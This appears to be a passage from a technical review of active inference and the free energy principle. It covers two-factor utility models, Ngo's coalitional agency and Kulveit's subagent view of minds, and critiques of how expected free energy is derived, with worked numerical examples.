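
### Utility as a separate factor

In *The utilitarian brain*, Hemmatian, Varshney and colleagues (2024) argue that reducing utility entirely to free energy requires unrealistic assumptions. They consider two such attempts. Friston (2010) treated value as the opposite of surprise, so that an agent most values the states it most expects to be in. In an account that Samuel Gershman discussed in 2019, reward is information gain.

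Hemmatian and colleagues use medical testing as one example of why value should not be equated with expectation. Suppose 10 people in 1,000 have cancer. Test A misses 20 per cent of cancers and gives false alarms to 1 per cent of healthy people, while test B misses 1 per cent of cancers and gives false alarms to 20 per cent of healthy people. Test A makes about 12 mistakes and test B about 198. But if a missed cancer is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, test B is far better, with a total loss of 298 against 2,010 for test A. Missing a cancer matters more than a false alarm even though cancer is the less expected result. They also point to people who have died for political ideals that they had almost no chance of achieving.

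A defender of the theory could say that evolution has led people to "expect" good health or good grades in a special sense. Hemmatian and colleagues reply that a student may think she will probably fail an exam and still study in the hope of passing. They add that defining expectation so broadly would make the theory almost impossible to test.

Treating reward as information gain has different problems. A hiker who sees the outline of a large animal at night could learn a lot by going closer, but will usually keep away in case it is a leopard. People sometimes forget unpleasant things on purpose, which increases their uncertainty. Whether people seek out uncertainty also depends on context. A student may choose the questions she is least sure about when practising, but in the exam she will avoid uncertain methods. Hemmatian and colleagues attribute the change to the higher stakes of a mistake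 in the exam.

These arguments are weak against an active inference agent with its own prior preference. A strong enough preference against meeting a leopard would outweigh the value of the information to the hiker, just as a sharper preference for food outweighed the animal's curiosity. A modeller could also give the student a sharper preference for correct answers in the exam than in practice. Hemmatian and colleagues criticise the claim that free energy can explain preferences without taking them as a separate input. They exempt models that include this input, and call them promising.

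As an alternative, they propose a model with two factors. For an action a in a situation s, with possible outcomes y, its value is

V(a | s) = α(s) [Σ_y p(y | s, a) U(y | s, a) − U(s)] − β(s) D_KL[p(y | s, a) ‖ p(y | s)].

The first part is the expected gain in utility over the present situation. The second penalizes actions that change the probabilities of outcomes, which the researchers use as a measure of prediction error. The weights α(s) and β(s) depend on the situation, so an agent can care mostly about utility in one situation and predictability in another.

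Suppose a diner can choose a familiar restaurant where the food is always decent, or a new one where it is equally likely to be great or terrible. A great meal has a utility of 10, a decent one 5 and a terrible one 2. Before she chooses, she expects a decent meal with probability 0.8, a great one with probability 0.1 and a terrible one with probability 0.1. The familiar restaurant has an expected utility of 5 and a divergence from these prior expectations of 0.223. The new one has an expected utility of 6 and a divergence of 1.609.

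| Weights | Familiar restaurant | New restaurant | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.7, β = 0.3 | 3.43 | 3.72 | New |
| α = 0.4, β = 0.6 | 1.87 | 1.43 | Familiar |

The diner's beliefs and utilities are the same in both rows, and her choice changes only because the weights do. Here the free energy factor makes her more conservative, whereas the information term in expected free energy would make her more adventurous. Hemmatian and colleagues say that one could write similar models for uncertainty reduction. As it stands, the equation closely resembles the theory of limited deliberation that Kuhn used, except that the weights vary with the situation.

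This flexibility is also a weakness, because the model can fit almost any choice if a theorist can choose new weights and utilities for every situation. Hemmatian and colleagues make the same complaint about a broad notion of expectation. They propose estimating the weights from data, but leave the methods and experiments to later work. A fair test would estimate a person's weights from some of her choices in a situation and use them to predict her other choices there.

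## The case for adding conflict between goals

Active inference models already contain conflicting goals. The diner's diet conflicts with her birthday, and the self-driving car's preference for the right lane conflicts with its aversion to honking. In both models, each goal has a weight, and the agent tends to do whatever scores best overall. Richard Ngo, an independent AI safety researcher formerly at OpenAI, argued in 2025 that this weighing doesn't capture how goals compete strategically, though he thinks active inference does describe how an agent's beliefs and goals develop together.

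### Ngo's argument

Ngo grants that expected utility theory works well for one-off choices between fixed options. He thinks it works less well for an agent that learns, because it separates goals from beliefs even though the agent builds both from the same concepts. Suppose the ward manager learns to distinguish honesty from bluntness. She will predict people's reactions differently and want something different, because part of what she used to value as honesty was bluntness. Utility theory takes her utility function as given, so it doesn't explain why her desires changed. It also fits poorly with the heuristics that people learn from experience. For example, the manager's rule of correcting mistakes on the spot isn't clearly a belief or a desire.

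Active inference avoids this separation. On Ngo's reading, a goal is a belief so rigid that when it conflicts with an observation, the agent finds it easier to change the world than the belief. Expected utility theory is then a special case if one ignores the value of information. One reader replied that this definition also counts biases, addictions and behaviour that people disown as goals. The definition fits active inference's account of movement better than its account of decisions, which keeps preferences separate from forecasts. Ngo also gives the theory generous credit for explaining how goals grow, since modellers wrote the preferences by hand in most of the simulations described so far.

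Ngo's main criticism concerns strategy between goals. The biggest obstacle to one goal is often another goal of the same agent, so he expects any goal that can learn from experience to develop ways of avoiding or winning such conflicts. For example, the manager's wish for peace with her brother might keep her from opening letters from his bank, so that her worry about his debts seldom arises. Ngo says human minds do seem to work this way, but he offers no experimental evidence and describes his understanding of active inference as incomplete.

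Ngo also wants a "scale-free" theory, one that applies the same principles to the parts of a mind, a person, a company and a country. An active inference agent cooperates within itself and deals strategically only with other agents, so the theory treats one level as special. Ngo's alternative, coalitional agency, treats every agent as a coalition of subagents that both cooperate and compete. A subagent is a cluster of beliefs and goals that are roughly consistent with each other. A cluster might concern a single object if the standard of consistency is strict, or be a whole ideology if the standard is loose. Ngo thinks the shards described in shard theory are too simple to serve as subagents, because some subagents are nearly as complex as a whole person.

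### Alice, Bob and the cake

To find out what a coalition would want, Ngo asks what happens when expected utility maximisers merge. The standard answer comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who proved that, under assumptions that seem reasonable, the merged agent's utility function is a weighted average of its members' functions. Ngo applies this to Alice and Bob, whose utilities are each proportional to how much cake they have. If there are ten cakes and Alice gets a of them, the merged agent maximises

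w a + (1 − w)(10 − a),

where w is Alice's weight. With w at 0.51, giving Alice everything is worth 5.1 and an equal split is worth 5, so Bob gets nothing. With w at 0.49, Alice gets nothing. With w at 0.5, every division is worth 5, and the slightest incentive could tip the agent into giving all the cake to one of them.

They could toss a coin for the cake, but an expected utility maximiser never strictly prefers a lottery to both of its outcomes, and the loser would have a strong incentive to break the agreement. Ngo wants a mechanism that keeps respecting both parties' interests after the merger. He cites Scott Garrabrant, who rejects the independence axiom because he thinks rational agents should be able to commit to values such as fairness. The active inference agent in the earlier coin example also violates independence, but not for the sake of fairness.

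Ngo therefore looks for decision procedures that are incentive-compatible, meaning that each party does best by following them honestly. For example, Alice and Bob can share a cake by having Alice cut and Bob choose. Alice cuts evenly because she expects Bob to take the larger piece, and neither has to trust what the other claims to want. Averaging their utilities is not incentive-compatible, since Alice could gain by exaggerating how much she likes cake.

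One reader pointed out that the cake example depends on utility being proportional to cake. If each person's utility is instead the square root of the number of cakes, equal weights lead to an equal split. The two utilities then add up to 2 × √5 = 4.47, compared with √10 = 3.16 if one person gets everything. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give Alice 6.9 cakes rather than all ten.

The same reader argued that even if utility is proportional to cake, Alice shouldn't mind getting nothing in some cases as long as she gets enough in others. Suppose she and Bob merge before they know whose cakes will take fewer resources to make. The merged agent is equally likely to be able to make either 12 cakes for Alice or 10 for Bob, or either 10 for Alice or 12 for Bob. If it gives them equal weight, it makes 12 cakes for whoever's take fewer resources, so each of them expects 0.5 × 12 = 6 cakes. If it always split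 its resources equally, each would expect only 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 5 = 5.5. Ngo accepted the reasoning but replied that such deals quickly fail when the bargaining is even slightly less than ideal. For example, once it is clear whose cakes take fewer resources, the other party gains nothing by keeping the agreement.

Another critic argued that two AI systems negotiating a merger would want a Pareto-efficient bargain, meaning one where neither could do better without the other doing worse. The critic said they would get one by creating an agent that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities. Ngo compared the merger to a marriage. If each spouse makes some of the decisions and they can't always consult, some decisions will clash, which is inefficient. It would be efficient for one spouse to decide everything while taking the other's interests into account, but the other couldn't rely on this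 continuing. Both therefore keep some power and accept some inefficiency. Another suggestion was that the parties could jointly build a successor whose program they can both check. Ngo answered that this solves the problem only if the program contains an explicit utility function, which an opaque neural network does not.

Ngo's replies are more convincing for separate people or AI systems than for the parts of one mind. The manager's concern for her brother is part of her mind, so it can't walk away from a bad bargain as Bob can. One commenter noted that the parts of an organism survive and reproduce together or not at all, so evolution favors cooperation among them more strongly than among separate organisms. Another suggested that subagents overlap and may cooperate because they share components. Ngo agrees that subagents share many facts and experiences, which should make it harder for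 one to deceive another.

### Markets, auctions and votes

Ngo proposes separate mechanisms for an agent's beliefs, plans and values. The usual way to combine conflicting predictions is to average them, weighted by precision. Suppose two clusters in the manager's mind estimate the chance that correcting her brother will cause a quarrel. The cluster concerned with money puts it at 0.2, and the cluster concerned with peace puts it at 0.4. With equal precision, the average is 0.3. Given the earlier utilities of 10 for a corrected mistake, −20 for a quarrel and 0 for silence, she speaks up whenever the chance is below 1/3, as it is here. But if the peace cluster exaggerates and reports 0.6, the average rises to 0.4 and she keeps quiet, so averaging rewards clusters for exaggerating.

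In a prediction market, the clusters would instead trade shares that pay 1 if a quarrel follows. If the peace cluster assigns a quarrel a probability of 0.4 but pays 0.6 a share to raise the price, its expected loss is 0.2 per share. Clusters that predict well grow richer and gain influence. Ngo expects them to specialise, so one cluster might trade mainly on events on the ward and another on events at home. The manager's beliefs would then depend on context because different clusters would set the price in each place.

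The market has a weakness in this example. If the high price leads the manager to keep quiet, nobody finds out whether speaking would have caused a quarrel, so nobody can settle the bets. The peace cluster then gets the outcome it favors without losing anything. The market works better for predictions that come true or false whatever she does.

Ngo has a different reason for not choosing plans through a prediction market. Someone who expects a complicated plan to succeed can profit by predicting any part of it, but someone who wants it to succeed has to coordinate every part, which requires giving a single plan control over many actions. In active inference, plans get this control according to their expected free energy. Ngo finds the calculation confusing but suspects that it gives subagents a reason to overrate their own plans.

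He prefers an auction, an idea he takes from BRIA, a theory of learning agents. Subagents bid for the right to carry out a plan, and the winner receives the plan's reward. Suppose the money cluster's plan is worth 6 and the peace cluster's plan is worth 7. If the agent picked the plan with the highest reported value, the money cluster could win by reporting 9. In the auction, it would have to pay 9 for a reward of 6. The peace cluster can bid slightly more than 6 and still gain.

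One commenter objected that a subagent might overbid to mislead its rivals and profit later. A proponent of active inference could also question the need for an auction. A standard model scores every policy using one set of forecasts and one set of preferences, so no subagent reports the value of its own plan. The incentive to overrate a plan arises only if a theorist divides the agent into subagents.

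Values need a different mechanism because no later event reveals which values were right. Ngo suggests a vote by random ballot, which Newberry and Ord proposed for a "parliament" of moral views. Each subagent votes for its favourite option, and the agent draws one vote at random. If the manager's candour has 70 per cent of the votes and her wish for harmony has 30 per cent, she has a 70 per cent chance of acting on candour's choice. A vote matters only if the agent draws it, so a subagent can't gain by voting for anything but its favourite.

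The subagents might still have reason to bargain. Suppose candour rates speaking up 10 and silence 0, harmony rates them the other way round, and both rate a private word afterwards 8. The ballot then has an expected value of 7 for candour and 3 for harmony, so both do better if they agree to vote for the private word. A weighted average would also choose the private word, at 8 against 7 for speaking up, without any bargaining. Unlike the average, though, the ballot doesn't depend on honest reports of how much each subagent values each option.

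### Kulveit's mind of many predictions

Jan Kulveit, a former physicist who now works on AI alignment, had already described a mind made of competing parts in *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* (2018). Starting from active inference, he supposes that a mind contains many subprograms. Each one tracks a variable, predicts a desirable value for it and signals a prediction error when the actual value differs. One might track hunger, while another, which needs much more computation, tracks social status. Kulveit offers this as a best guess and notes that he has no formal training in cognitive neuroscience. More recently, he has described the essay as still mostly right, and he recommends Ngo's work on scale-free agency.

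Kulveit thinks a utility function describes a subprogram better than a whole person. The person's behaviour is the outcome of a game between subprograms, and that outcome need not maximise anything. He illustrates this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly but both would do better if they both cooperated.

Suppose one part of the manager wants to finish the staff rota this evening and another wants her to rest. The table gives the value of each outcome, first to the part that wants the rota done and then to the part that wants rest.

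| | Rest compromises | Rest insists |
|---|---|---|
| Rota compromises | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Rota insists | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each part does better by insisting, whatever the other does. If both insist, she sits at her desk with the television on and neither works nor rests properly. Working until nine and then stopping would be better for both parts, so any weighted average of their utilities with positive weights would rank this compromise above the bad evening.

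Kulveit expects people to behave more like utility maximisers when one part is in control or when the parts bargain successfully. For example, he thinks people are fairly consistent when they exchange shares for money, but many will trade money, free time and friendship at very different rates in different situations. This pattern would fit his model, but a single agent whose preferences depend on context could also produce it.

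One critic accepted that people may have many parts, but said the argument doesn't need predictive processing. If Friston is right, the critic added, even clumps of matter come to behave like agents, so a collection of subagents should too. In *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), Kulveit says he knows of no good formalism for a "superagent" composed of subagents, where it is useful to treat both levels as agents. This description often fits a corporation, but not a random crowd. Shallow Review's *Aligning what?* estimates that the research direction that includes Ngo and Kulveit has the equivalent of only 5 to 10 full-time researchers.

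### How scattered values become a system

A mind might also resolve conflicts by changing its values. In one such process, which Ngo calls value systematisation, an agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. His clearest example is utilitarianism, which replaces many moral intuitions with the aim of maximising welfare. The agent has to balance simplicity against preserving what it already values. In *Coalitional agency* (2024), Ngo connects resistance to this process with the familiar argument that agents have a reason to protect their existing goals, because they are less likely to achieve a goal once they stop pursuing it.

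Kulveit sees no need for a special process. He thinks that people run models at many levels of abstraction, and that each level balances prediction errors from more concrete levels against those from more abstract ones. A person learns a general goal of staying warm, and more abstract sub-goals about clothing, from the sensation of cold and a fixed prior about body temperature. These goals form a hierarchy of increasing abstraction. Kulveit thinks the interesting question is how the brain keeps this hierarchy mostly stable.

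Ngo replied that this describes low-level systematisation, such as forming the concept of a cat after seeing a dozen cats. He thinks explicit reasoning about values may need additional mechanisms, because some people do much more of it than others of similar intelligence. Kulveit answered that it may be the same error reduction applied to language. Famous phrases about inalienable rights sound to him like words that matched people's intuitions rather than the product of much abstract reasoning. He also doubts that many self-described utilitarians have unified their values. They seem to him to have a somewhat confused verbal part that conflicts with their other parts and sometimes suppresses them.

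Another participant brought up interviews by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who asked people about harmless acts that break taboos. Students at the University of Pennsylvania were the only group of the 12 in which a majority, 73 per cent, tolerated the most shocking act, and they gave reasons for their judgements easily. Working-class adults a few blocks away were often puzzled to be asked for a reason. The habit of justifying values by general principles therefore seems to depend on upbringing and education, which supports Ngo's distinction. Kulveit could reply that education teaches people to notice inconsistencies in what they say, and that they then resolve these through ordinary error reduction.

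Ngo also disagreed with another commenter about whether conflicts between values resolve themselves. The commenter, who cited Friston's work, proposed treating each moral rule as a probability distribution over one's own actions and converting the probabilities into utilities. Ngo objected that two rules clash in only a small part of the distribution, so arbitrary details decide the hard cases. Suppose the manager's preferences give telling a lie a probability of 0.002 and hurting a friend 0.001. If she must do one, she lies, because its log preference is higher by ln 2 = 0.693. If hurting a friend had a probability of 0.003, she would tell the hurtful truth, by a margin of 0.405. A change of 0.002 reverses her choice, though it would hardly affect her behaviour on an ordinary day.

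### Groups of active inference agents

Proponents of active inference can reply to Ngo that their theory already covers agents composed of agents. If a group has its own boundary, one can treat it as a larger active inference agent, as with cells that form an organ or organs that form a body. *As One and Many* (2024) examines how the model of such a group relates to the models of its members.

In the simulations, a group repeatedly chose among three options. One led to a particular outcome with probability 0.8, and the other two did so with probability 0.2. One agent passed on the results, between 4 and 100 internal agents voted, and a final agent picked each option with a probability equal to that option's share of the votes. The researchers then treated the group as a single agent and estimated its action precision, which measures how consistently it takes the action it rates most highly.

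When the members were identical, the group had the same precision as each member. When their precision varied, the group's precision rose with the members' average precision. Always following the majority made the group much more consistent. But when the members had different preferences, their votes conflicted and the group's precision fell sharply.

The final agent in effect uses Ngo's random ballot, so active inference agents can take part in at least one of his mechanisms. However, the fitted model represents conflict between them as noise. Suppose 60 of 100 members want the outcome that the first of three options usually brings, 40 want to avoid it, and all vote accordingly. The group picks the first option 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 20 per cent of the time. An indecisive individual who wanted that outcome could make the same choices. The members also had no beliefs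 about each other, so they could not bargain, form alliances or mislead anyone. The researchers suggest adding competing and untruthful agents in later work.

Other studies model strategic interaction, but between separate agents. In *Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions*, Ruiz-Serra, Sweeney and Harré (2024) have active inference agents play games such as the prisoner's dilemma, and find that the group's expected free energy is not necessarily minimised. This resembles the manager's wasted evening, where each part pursues its own goal and the result is bad for both.

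Hyland, Gavenčiak and colleagues, including Kulveit, developed a general solution concept for such games in *Free-Energy Equilibria* (2024). In a free-energy equilibrium, each agent's policy minimises that agent's free energy, given what the others do. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* (2025) warns that a game typically has many equilibria, and that a group may settle into one where a few agents control the others to their detriment. If the players were a person's goals, the equivalent might be an ambition that crowds out friendship and health.

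*Coalition Free Energy and Adaptive Precision in Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2026) applies free energy to coalitions directly. It gives each coalition C a value v(C) and a probability

P(C) ∝ exp(βv(C)),

where β is a precision. Suppose two agents are worth 1 each when they act alone and 3 when they act together. If these are the only possible coalitions and β is 1, the agents act together with probability 0.79. The formula shows which coalitions are likely, but not the offers, threats or lies that lead to them.

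Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, prove that a single agent with limited deliberation chooses as though it were playing a game against an imaginary adversary who can lower the utility of its options. If two options have utilities of 1 and 0, the adversary's best strategy is to lower the better option's utility by 1, which leaves the agent indifferent between them. The adversary is a mathematical device, though, and doesn't represent another of the agent's goals.

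### Strategy within one agent

Active inference has models of strategic interaction between agents and models of groups that act as one agent, but none of these studies treats the goals of a single agent as players in a game. They leave the gap that Ngo describes, though the mathematics would allow a modeller to fill it by giving each goal its own beliefs about the other goals.

Ngo has since moved closer to active inference. In *On Goal-Models* (2026), he proposes replacing utility functions with goal-models, which represent how an agent wants the world to be, the way a world-model represents how it is. For example, an architect's ideal of a cathedral includes how the parts fit together, but she may not be able to use it to score every other possible cathedral. Ngo also suggests that people choose goals that maintain their identities, such as being a good person, and avoid evidence that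 might disprove those identities. Such an identity is much like a rigid belief.

He is still dissatisfied with defining a model by the predictions it produces. He compares this to defining a parliament by the laws it passes, which leaves out the disagreement and bargaining behind them. He wants to know how the many partial models come to agree enough to make one prediction, and allows that active inference researchers may have a better account that he hasn't come across. One commenter liked his emphasis on local processes but remained sceptical about the details of coalitional agency.

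Whether psychology needs an account of conflict between goals depends on whether a person's goals plan against each other. In the standard model, the woman leaves most of her cash at home before an evening out because she has a single preference and forecasts her own behaviour. If she borrows money once she is in the bar, a preference that changes with context could explain that too. It would be harder to explain why, while still at home and hoping to stay sober, she suggests a bar that takes cards and gives some other reason for choosing it. If she found a way round each new precaution before the evening began, that would be evidence that one of her goals has its own strategy.

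## Whether expected free energy is derived or assumed

Proponents of active inference say that their agents need no added bonus for exploration because curiosity follows from minimising free energy. The theory would then explain why agents explore. But if curiosity does not follow from minimising free energy, the information term in expected free energy is itself an added bonus.

The usual argument for expected free energy starts from the free energy principle. If everything in an agent changes so as to reduce free energy, its choice of policy must do so too. The agent must therefore expect to pursue policies that will keep its free energy low. This argument needs a definition of free energy for observations the agent hasn't made yet. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, point out that researchers had assumed expected free energy was the right definition.

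### The free energy of the future

Variational free energy compares the model with the agent's belief after an observation. The obvious way to extend it is to keep the same expression and average it over the observations that a policy could bring. Millidge and colleagues call the result the free energy of the future:

FEF(π) = E_q(o, s | π)[ln q(s | o, π) − ln p*(o, s)].

Expected free energy is slightly different:

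G(π) = E_q(o, s | π)[ln q(s | π) − ln p*(o, s)].

The first formula contains the belief that the agent will hold after the observation, q(s | o, π), and the second contains the belief it holds before, q(s | π). The average difference between the logarithms of these two beliefs is the information gain, so

G(π) = FEF(π) − information gain.

Expected free energy therefore rewards curiosity because its definition subtracts information gain, a subtraction that the original free energy does not require. In perception, the same quantity increases free energy. When the ward manager heard a formal greeting on the phone, her belief that the call was about work moved from 0.5 to 0.8, which added 0.193 to her free energy as complexity. An informal greeting would have moved her belief equally far the other way, so 0.193 is also the information she could expect to gain by answering.

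Millidge and colleagues conclude that an agent minimising the free energy of the future would explore as little as possible. This conclusion depends on how the modeller builds preferences into p*(o, s). If the modeller replaces the likelihood p(o | s) with the preference, information gain counts against a policy. If the modeller combines the preference p*(o) with the correct posterior, as in the usual formula, the free energy of the future equals the negative of the expected log preference. The agent is then an ordinary expected utility maximiser, which neither seeks nor avoids information for its own sake. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* describes this choice as a convention rather than a consequence of the framework.

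Free energy is useful partly because it is an upper bound on surprisal, and the subtraction also removes this property. The free energy of the future is likewise an upper bound on the expected surprisal of outcomes under the agent's preferences. With exact inference, expected free energy is never more than that surprisal, so reducing it does not limit the surprisal. In the earlier food example, the hungry animal moves from option A, where food turns up at random on 70 per cent of visits, to option B, a patch that is always full or always empty. Its expected free energy falls from 0.765 to 0.511, but its expected surprisal rises from 0.765 to 1.204.

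A proponent can answer that the animal will use what it learns to reduce its surprisal later. Millidge and colleagues accept this as a practical reason to explore but note that designers of exploration bonuses give the same reason.

They also examine attempts to derive expected free energy from expected surprisal. One attempt reaches the right expression but averages over states and observations as if they were independent. Correcting the average requires assuming either that they are independent or that observations don't change the agent's beliefs. Either assumption makes the information gain zero, so the derivation works only when the agent can learn nothing from its observations.

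Millidge and colleagues' own proposal is that an agent should make the future it forecasts resemble the future it prefers. It then minimises

FEEF(π) = D_KL[q(o, s | π) ‖ p*(o, s)],

which they call the free energy of the expected future. This formula contains the same information gain as expected free energy. It also turns into variational free energy once the observation arrives, so a single objective could cover perception and planning. But it equals expected free energy minus ambiguity, which makes noisy outcomes more attractive. The table shows what each formula implies for the hungry animal, with a preference of 0.9 for food. Lower scores are better.

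| Quantity minimised | Option A | Option B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free energy of the future, preference combined with the posterior | 0.765 | 1.204 | A |
| Free energy of the future, preference in place of the likelihood | 0.765 | 1.897 | A |
| Expected free energy | 0.765 | 0.511 | B |
| Free energy of the expected future | 0.154 | 0.511 | A |

Only expected free energy leads the animal to the patch it could learn about. The free energy of the expected future gives the same scores as Kuhn's utility maximiser with limited deliberation. It also depends on its own assumption, that agents try to match their forecasts to their preferences. Millidge and colleagues leave open which of these objectives, if any, the free energy principle requires.

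### Four formulas and two definitions

Modellers write expected free energy in four ways, and *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, by Champion, Bowman and colleagues, examines whether all four follow from one definition. The first combines risk over outcomes with ambiguity, the second combines information gain with expected log preference, and the third uses risk over hidden states. The fourth combines the entropy of the forecast states with an "expected energy", the average of −ln p*(o, s). The paper keeps the agent's forecast strictly separate from its target, the distribution that represents its preferences. This separation matters because Bayes' rule holds within a single distribution, and some earlier derivations had applied it to a mixture of several.

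They try two of the formulas as the basic definition.

| Formula | If risk over outcomes plus ambiguity is the definition | If risk over states plus ambiguity is the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Risk over outcomes plus ambiguity | Recovered | Not recovered |
| Information gain and expected log preference | Recovered | Not recovered |
| Risk over states plus ambiguity | Recovered as an upper bound | Recovered |
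| Entropy and expected energy | Recovered as an upper bound | Recovered |
| Justification for the definition itself | None found | The agent is assumed to reach its preferred states |

One definition of expected free energy has a justification but doesn't lead to the formula that contains information gain. Another does lead to that formula but has no rigorous justification in the reviewed literature. This weakens the claim that curiosity has been derived more than it weakens the claim that curiosity is useful.

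Even the definition that recovers all four formulas has a restriction. It requires the target to have the same likelihood as the agent's model, so that preferred states produce outcomes in the way that states really do. Suppose an animal finds food on 60 per cent of its visits to a rich patch and 40 per cent of its visits to a poor one. Its preference gives food a probability of 0.8. If x is the preferred probability of being in the rich patch, then

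0.6x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.8,

so x = 2, which is not a probability. The animal would find food only 60 per cent of the time even if it were always in the rich patch. With this likelihood, only preferences for food between 0.4 and 0.6 are compatible with some preference over patches. For example, 0.55 corresponds to a preference of 0.75 for the rich patch. The restriction disappears only when each state produces its own distinct observation with certainty.

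A modeller can still build a working agent with a preference of 0.8 for food if she chooses one formula and keeps to it. Problems arise if she switches formulas or gives the agent preferences over both states and outcomes. Champion and colleagues consider preferences over states safer, but these are hard to specify when a neural network has learned the states and nobody knows what they represent. *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (2026) also warns against treating the two kinds of risk as interchangeable.

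Older presentations of the theory have a further problem. Suppose the target shares both the likelihood p(o | s) and the posterior p(s | o) with the agent's ordinary model. By Bayes' rule,

p(o | s) p(s) / p(o) = p(o | s) p*(s) / p*(o).

The likelihood cancels, and p(s) and p*(s) must be equal because each sums to 1. The agent could then prefer only the distribution of states it already expects. Champion and colleagues find that newer presentations avoid this by dropping the requirement that the posteriors match.

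Friston and his colleagues have also tried to derive expected free energy from physics. According to Champion and colleagues, the derivation covers systems with almost no random fluctuations, in which an observation identifies the state. All four formulas then agree, and ambiguity is zero. Friston's group keeps the ambiguity term in applications so that agents will seek unambiguous situations. But agents in a POMDP typically can't identify the state from their observations, so the derivation doesn't extend to them. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) still uses the formula for expected free energy from this work. It produces planning by giving the agent a prior that favours paths with low expected free energy, which makes the rule for choosing policies part of the model.

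### Adding epistemic priors

In *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) prove that one can recover expected free energy by changing the model and leaving free energy as it is. They use the two epistemic priors described earlier, one over policies and one over states, and add a third that makes the agent curious about its model's parameters, θ. This prior is proportional to exp(D_KL[q(θ | o, s) ‖ q(θ | s)]), so it favours pairs of observations and states that would teach the agent more about θ.

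In the food example, option B's two equally likely states have an entropy of 0.693, so the prior over policies gives B a weight of exp(0.693) = 2, against 1 for option A. The prior over states gives A a weight of exp(−0.611) = 0.543, because its outcomes are random, and B a weight of 1. Together, these priors favour B by about 3.7 to 1 before the animal's preferences are considered. The animal explores because its model is built on the assumption that it will tend to choose options like B.

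These priors are also unusual because they depend on beliefs the agent is still working out, whereas an ordinary prior is fixed before the agent draws its conclusions. The computer has to find beliefs and priors that fit each other, which it did reliably in the paper's tests. Nuijten and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the priors to produce expected free energy, not for their plausibility.

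The same method can produce almost any rule for choosing policies. To make an agent minimise some score X(π), a theorist can set the prior over policies proportional to exp(−X(π)). Minimising variational free energy then gives each policy a probability proportional to exp(−X(π)), provided nothing else in the model distinguishes the policies. The agent pursues utility if X is minus expected utility, and avoids learning if X is information gain. The proof therefore establishes that choosing policies by expected free energy is compatible with minimising variational free energy, but choosing them to avoid learning is also compatible with it.

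In *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026) find that epistemic priors are not enough for proper planning. An agent that assumes it will reach its goal, and then infers what it must have done, can rely on luck. If it assumes it will end up rich, for example, it may infer that it bought the winning lottery ticket. To prevent this, they add a penalty for uncertainty about which action follows each state, a correction that Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues proposed in 2024. They also rewrite the epistemic priors as explicit entropy terms added to the free energy. In their account, only the choice of these terms is specific to active inference.

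The epistemic priors do affect behaviour. In a T-maze, an agent with these priors went to the cue in all 200 episodes, while agents without them never went to the cue and found the reward about half the time. However, the planning correction worked as well as the priors in a task where the agent had to find a key and unlock a door. With either one alone, the agent succeeded in 89 per cent of episodes, compared with 4 per cent with neither. It could see the key and the door as it moved around, so it didn't need a separate motive to look for them.

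### Testing the principle and testing models

Proponents of the free energy principle accept that experiments cannot refute it, but a mathematician can still find an error in a proof or show that its assumptions are too narrow. Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues did this kind of work on simple linear systems. In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) agree that the results are accurate but deny that they undermine the principle.

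One can also describe a system by a free energy without learning much about it. When inference is exact, the minimum of variational free energy equals surprisal, so anyone who can assign probabilities to a system's behaviour can write down a free energy for it. A fair die that lands on six has a surprisal of ln 6 = 1.792, although it performs no inference. *System-level nonequivalence* makes the general point that this identity is no evidence that a system has a generative model, updates beliefs or minimises free energy.

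*The Emperor's New Pseudo-Theory* goes further and calls the principle unscientific. It argues that the principle cannot be falsified and specifies no mechanisms, and that active inference is ordinary feedback control under a new name. This criticism is fair when someone offers the principle alone as an explanation of what a brain does, but a specific model can be shown to be wrong. If a model predicts that the ward manager will keep quiet at home nine times out of ten, and she speaks up half the time, the model is wrong. The test is weak if the modeller then changes the manager's assumed preferences to match the result, so the modeller has to set them beforehand or estimate them from her other choices.

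An untestable principle may still help people find good models. *Thoughts on the Falsifiability of the Free Energy Principle* (2020) compares the principle of least action in physics with an invented "Principle of Prime Action", under which a particle always moves so that a quantity called its action is a prime number. Nobody could refute the invented principle, because a theorist can always choose equations that make the action prime. The principle of least action is better because it leads to simple equations. By this standard, the free energy principle is supported if it leads modellers to simpler models that predict as well as the alternatives.

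Gershman (2019), in *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?*, works out which predictions are distinctive. He argues that without knowing this, we could not tell which assumption is responsible for a model's success or failure.

| Version of the theory | Prediction | Distinctive? |
|---|---|---|
| Perception, with beliefs of any form | Beliefs follow Bayes' rule | No, every exact Bayesian theory predicts this |
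| Perception, with beliefs that treat related facts as independent | Systematic errors, such as effects of the order of the evidence | Yes, compared with exact Bayesian inference |
| Predictive coding | Predictions travel down the levels of the brain and errors travel up | Yes, but it needs several further assumptions |
| Action, when each policy has a certain outcome | The agent seeks the most information | No, the theory of experimental design predicts this |
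| Action, when outcomes are random | The agent also avoids variable outcomes | Yes, compared with seeking information alone |
| Planning, when utility equals log preference | The agent seeks reward and information | No, Bayesian decision theory can predict both |

To derive predictive coding, for example, a theorist must assume that the model has levels, that beliefs about different states are independent and bell-shaped, that a particular approximation to free energy is good enough, and that the brain improves its beliefs in small steps. If an experiment found no error signals, any of these assumptions could be wrong. Finding the signals would support the combination but add little support for the general principle.

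Two of Gershman's conclusions depend on the version of active inference. His prediction that agents avoid variable outcomes comes from a formula that scores outcomes by the agent's forecast. If the agent's preferences are separate from its forecast, it can favour variable outcomes. For example, a paraglider might rather risk a chasm than walk up a safe hill. Gershman also says that valuing information isn't distinctive to active inference. He is right about useful information, but valuing information that the agent can never use is distinctive.

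### Inferring beliefs and preferences from choices

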